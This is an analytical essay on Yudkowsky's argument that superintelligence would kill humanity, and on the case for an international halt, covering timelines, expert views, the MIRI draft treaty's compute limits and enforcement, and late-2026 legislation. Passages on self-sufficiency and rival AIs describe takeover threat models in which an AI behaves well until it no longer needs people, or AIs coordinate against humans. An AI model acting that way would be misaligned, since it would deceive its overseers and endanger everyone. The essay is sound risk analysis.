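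The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Amodei does not engage with the actual arguments. He adds that Amodei considers only modest gains beyond human geniuses. The complaint is reasonable because Amodei himself says that AIs become more coherent over long tasks as they grow more capable. Present models may therefore be a poor guide to how single-minded later ones will be, but this leaves Yudkowsky's prediction uncertain too.

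In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the underlying theory with the mathematics of choice. He found that even if agents' desires are assumed to be random, rational agents lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. This supports the idea of convergence, but it falls far short of showing that nearly every goal leads to everyone's death.

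An AI might also have a limited goal, which would make B small. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck its count. But if it is already 99.9999 per cent sure, further checking can add at most a millionth of the goal's full value. Bostrom says the AI carries on only if checking has no relevant downside and nothing better to do comes up, so even a slight downside would stop it. The example shows that a goal that sounds modest may not be safe, but that a small penalty for side effects could make a large difference. Developers would have to instil that penalty through training, like the humility Schwitzgebel hopes for, and Yudkowsky does not believe they can do so reliably.

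A little concern for people might also be enough, because sparing them could take very little of an AI's resources. One contributor to the forum discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* suggested that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors might leave a gap for the Earth. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that gave human survival even that share of its total concern would have a reason to leave the gap.

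In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to care about humans even a little, and think its other preferences would distort that care if it did. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI might likewise preserve an edited version of humanity. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or move everyone into a computer simulation and leave them there. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples are a strong case against expecting a good future from a little kindness, but a weaker case for extinction, because in several of them people, or something close to people, survive.

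Several AIs might keep one another in check, which would raise C, but this would protect people only if some of the AIs wanted to protect them. Thiessen writes in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* that Yudkowsky usually replies that the AIs would coordinate with each other but not with us. Thiessen thinks this is probably true but not very persuasive, and prefers to argue that attack is easier than defence. An AI guarding a house would have to control much of the world outside it, since a rival could cut off the power from far away. Amodei also doubts that AIs would keep one another in check, because companies train them in similar ways and the same fault could appear in all of them. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how rival superintelligences would affect one another's plans, and that this may be an important qualification to his argument.

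The most concrete obstacle is that an AI needs people to keep it running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AIs could maintain and expand their own power stations, mines and chip factories if every human died. Cotra says an AI would seem to need this ability before it could wipe out humanity. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs, and thinks AIs will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

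Lee's main reason is that machines take longer to spread than people expect. Robot hands are still much worse than human ones, and a robot that breaks down every week is not much use. Chip factories also depend on practical knowledge that no textbook contains. Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their brains than their bodies, and that AIs could learn missing skills by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky's example of grass supports her by showing that such things can exist. But engineers have built excellent aeroplanes and are still nowhere near building a bird, so Lee's comparison with flight suggests that a thing's existence in nature doesn't show how hard it would be to build.

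If Lee is right, a superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep many people alive for decades, giving them that long to discover its goals. But on Yudkowsky's account, it would behave well throughout, while companies built the robots it needed because they were profitable. It might also need fewer willing helpers than one would expect. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

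## The call for an international halt

According to the machine-extracted quotations, Yudkowsky compared people who enjoy their chatbots to people dancing through a field of daisies that ends at a cliff. He did not tell Williamson how far away the cliff is, but he wants governments to halt AI development well before anyone reaches it.

### How soon

Spoken Goods reports that Yudkowsky thought nobody could predict the date, but that the two or three years some AI companies give might be plausible. Larger versions of present systems might be enough, or the field might need one more advance on the scale of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that current AI depends on. He cited the physicist Enrico Fermi and the Wright brothers as evidence that experts misjudge such things.

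The Wright story is accurate. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. The Fermi story is less clear. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Fermi said in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was a remote possibility, and explained that he meant about 10 per cent. He ran the first one himself in 1942. Things with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen, so this hardly proves that he misjudged it. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was in the room, said that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it, which is closer to Yudkowsky's point.

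Experts have also predicted advances far too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The history therefore supports a wide range of dates, including near ones, but doesn't favor a short timeline in particular.

Evidence from the year after the interview makes the near dates harder to dismiss. METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), estimates the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the figure was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that pace held, the figure would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after

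3.6 × log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 22 months

or around September 2028. Nothing guarantees that the pace will hold, and tasks with checkable answers are easier to train for than most work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of the same month. Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A year earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cited independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ran from 2028 to 2033. The new forecast rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up work at one company, which is weak evidence for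 so precise a date. Yudkowsky's proposal, however, requires only a real chance that the time is short.

### Why many experts worry less

Yudkowsky attributed many experts' calm about AI to income and self-persuasion, and cited leaded petrol and cigarettes as precedents. Leaded petrol was a slightly better fuel, but it damaged the brains of millions of children. Some of the men who sold it were sincere. Thomas Midgley, who developed the lead additive, suffered lead poisoning in 1923, and the next year he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

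The explanation fits cigarettes less well. In 2006 an American federal court found that tobacco companies had knowingly deceived the public for decades, which is lying rather than self-deception. The difference matters because private papers can show that a liar knew the truth, but they won't show this about someone who sincerely believed what he said.

Yudkowsky also said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now plays the danger down to mass unemployment. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Since then he has acquired a large stake in how dangerous AI is judged to be, but he has also seen ten years of evidence, and either could explain his change of tone.

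According to Spoken Goods, Yudkowsky treated people's motives as a separate question from who is right. Denials from people with a stake in AI, like the politeness of chatbots, are weak evidence either way. Yudkowsky is open to the same suspicion because of who funds his institute. He answered that he could admit error without losing his livelihood. This follows the advice in his 2008 essay *Leave a Line of Retreat* that people judge a belief more honestly once they have planned how they would live without it.

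Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Their alarm is more informative because they stand to lose money if their employers slow down. It supports Yudkowsky's view that the danger is serious, but it counts against his explanation of why experts stay calm, since high salaries evidently did not keep these employees calm. It also falls well short of his forecast, because a model can be too dangerous to release without being able to kill everyone.

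Many experts less worried than Yudkowsky are still quite worried. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at everything. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. These experts and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the risk is 10 per cent or nearly 100, but a halt might make sense at either figure.

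### From the TIME article to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky called for an international agreement, including the United States and China, to stop raising AI capabilities. He asked voters to contact their representatives and to sign up to march. He thought many politicians felt able to talk about AI and jobs but not about extinction, and he wanted voters to show them that they could talk about extinction too. He admitted that public opinion is hard to predict, since he had not expected it to shift as it did after ChatGPT's release.

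Yudkowsky had made a starker version of the proposal in TIME on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He thought a pause was better than nothing but did not sign, because he thought making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a record of every AI chip sold and a limit on computing power that would fall as training became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

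Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he replied that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation. He accepted that most treaties bind only their signatories and that attacking a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, turned the idea into a draft agreement in November 2025, a few weeks after the interview. They measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic:

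| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The prohibition on further training of an existing model starts at 10²³ FLOP. By the draft's estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, so nobody could legally train an equivalent from scratch by the same method. People could go on using existing models, and narrow systems such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

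Inspectors would enforce the limits by watching the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision the draft uses, so 16 of them running flat out would reach the prohibited level after

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

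which is two years. They would pass the lower threshold in about a week. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule easily, but it could not quickly train a forbidden model.

Watching chips would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues put the historical improvement at a factor of three a year. A model that needs a hundred times the permitted computing today would fit under the limit after

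ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

They would therefore also ban research that advances general AI, and check compliance by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in risky organisations and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes such monitoring conceivable.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each holds a veto. Members could demand up to 20 inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours, but the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Either power could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Each would have to rely on its own spies and on a clause that lets any member act alone against a serious violation. Sanctions and visa bans would normally come first, then sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military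 strikes. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain open to attack if it tried to build a superintelligence.

### Would leaders agree to stop?

Yudkowsky based his hope on the Cold War. Many people thought nuclear war was inevitable, but he argued that leaders avoided it because they knew they would die in it too. If today's leaders came to believe that superintelligence would kill them too, he argued, they would agree not to build it.

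The comparison shows that fear for their own lives can restrain leaders from using nuclear weapons, but Yudkowsky wants them to refrain from building superintelligence. Leaders showed much less restraint in building nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union made tens of thousands of warheads, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb. The treaty may still have done a great deal of good despite four failures in half a century, but Yudkowsky thinks a single failure with superintelligence would end humanity.

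Leaders also knew what a nuclear bomb did because they had seen Hiroshima. They have seen no such demonstration of superintelligence, and if Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, they will not see one in time to learn from it. Nobody expected to get rich by starting a nuclear war, but a leader who thinks superintelligence will probably go well has a strong reason to want it.

Suppose that a leader values a successful superintelligence at 1, a world in which nobody builds one at 0, and extinction at −20. The numbers are only for illustration and do not come from Yudkowsky. If the leader puts the risk of extinction at *p*, building is worth

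(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 1 − 21*p*

This is better than nobody building whenever *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. A leader who gave more weight to future generations would accept only a lower risk, but the choice would still depend on the leader's own belief about *p*.

A rival changes the sum. Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds anyway after the leader stops. Assume that the rival's AI is equally risky, that its success is worth nothing to the leader, and that taking part in the race does not add to the risk. Stopping is then worth −20*pq*, and building looks better whenever

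*p* < 1 / (21 − 20*q*)

The threshold rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent if there is an even chance that the rival builds, and to 33 per cent if the chance is 90 per cent. A leader who is certain that the rival will build has no reason to stop at any level of risk short of certainty. A leader who believes the risk is 10 per cent, roughly the figure many experts give, will stop only if the chance that the rival builds anyway is below 55 per cent. One who believes it is 95 per cent will stop even when 99 per cent sure that the rival will build.

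If leaders shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty of catastrophe, they could easily agree to a halt. They don't, so the proposal depends on trust, or on verification good enough to replace it. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* also saw distrust between the two countries as the obstacle. A race probably does add to the risk, because competitors have less time to be careful, and this strengthens the case for stopping.

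### Objections to a halt

Verification is the most practical difficulty. Training frontier models takes thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that research into other kinds of AI would be easier to hide, because it might need only a few people and ordinary computers. They also considered their plan sufficient only "if implemented today", in late 2025. They wanted the halt to begin before AIs could do much of AI research, because after that, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI is already speeding up research at one company, governments may now need a more intrusive treaty than the one MIRI drafted.

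A secret project could also undo everyone else's restraint. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services and whistleblowers to find most large projects, and think that if the United States alone had halted, a Chinese company would have caught up in only about six months. The halt would therefore be backed by the threat of force, which drew the angriest reactions in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a debate about the 2023 article on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter wrote that risking nuclear war makes sense for somebody who is 99 per cent sure of doom but is "absolutely insane" at the 20 per cent or less that the commenter attributed to most experts. Others pointed to Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so these cases are little help in judging a strike on China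 or Russia.

The commenter's objection is strong, and it applies more to enforcing the halt than to the halt itself. A 10 per cent risk of extinction can justify a treaty that both powers want and verify without justifying the bombing of a nuclear power that refuses. Another commenter argued that people who know their view is unusual should be slow to act on it, but saw less harm in recommending it to governments, which also hear from everyone else.

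A long halt would also delay more capable AI, which might save some of the about 60 million people who die each year. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up benefits and could last for decades, but argue that a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone is worse. This argument is convincing for someone who accepts the 10 per cent figure, but much less so for someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand.

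Critics also fear the power that a halt would give to governments, which would track researchers and control the largest computers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, with nobody able to remove them. The comparison favours a halt if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is far off, people would live under surveillance for decades before the danger was close.

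### Where proposals stood in late 2026

Support for a ban had started to grow by the time of the interview. Three days earlier, a group of researchers and public figures had published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain.

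In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and commit the country to seeking a worldwide ban. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than Yudkowsky's. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including in the technology industry, resisted a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, did not endorse the ban and preferred "a more measured approach".

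Existing laws do not require a halt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. These laws might give governments earlier warning, but they set no upper limit on what anyone may build, so a company can obey both and still train a superintelligence.

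During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that the Chinese version of the announcement refers only to AI. In November, ahead of another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development.

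MIRI's staged plan also begins with transparency and measures to build confidence, so the dialogue could become a first step towards a halt. Trump has given little sign that he wants the later steps. He told the United Nations in the week of Xi's visit that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".
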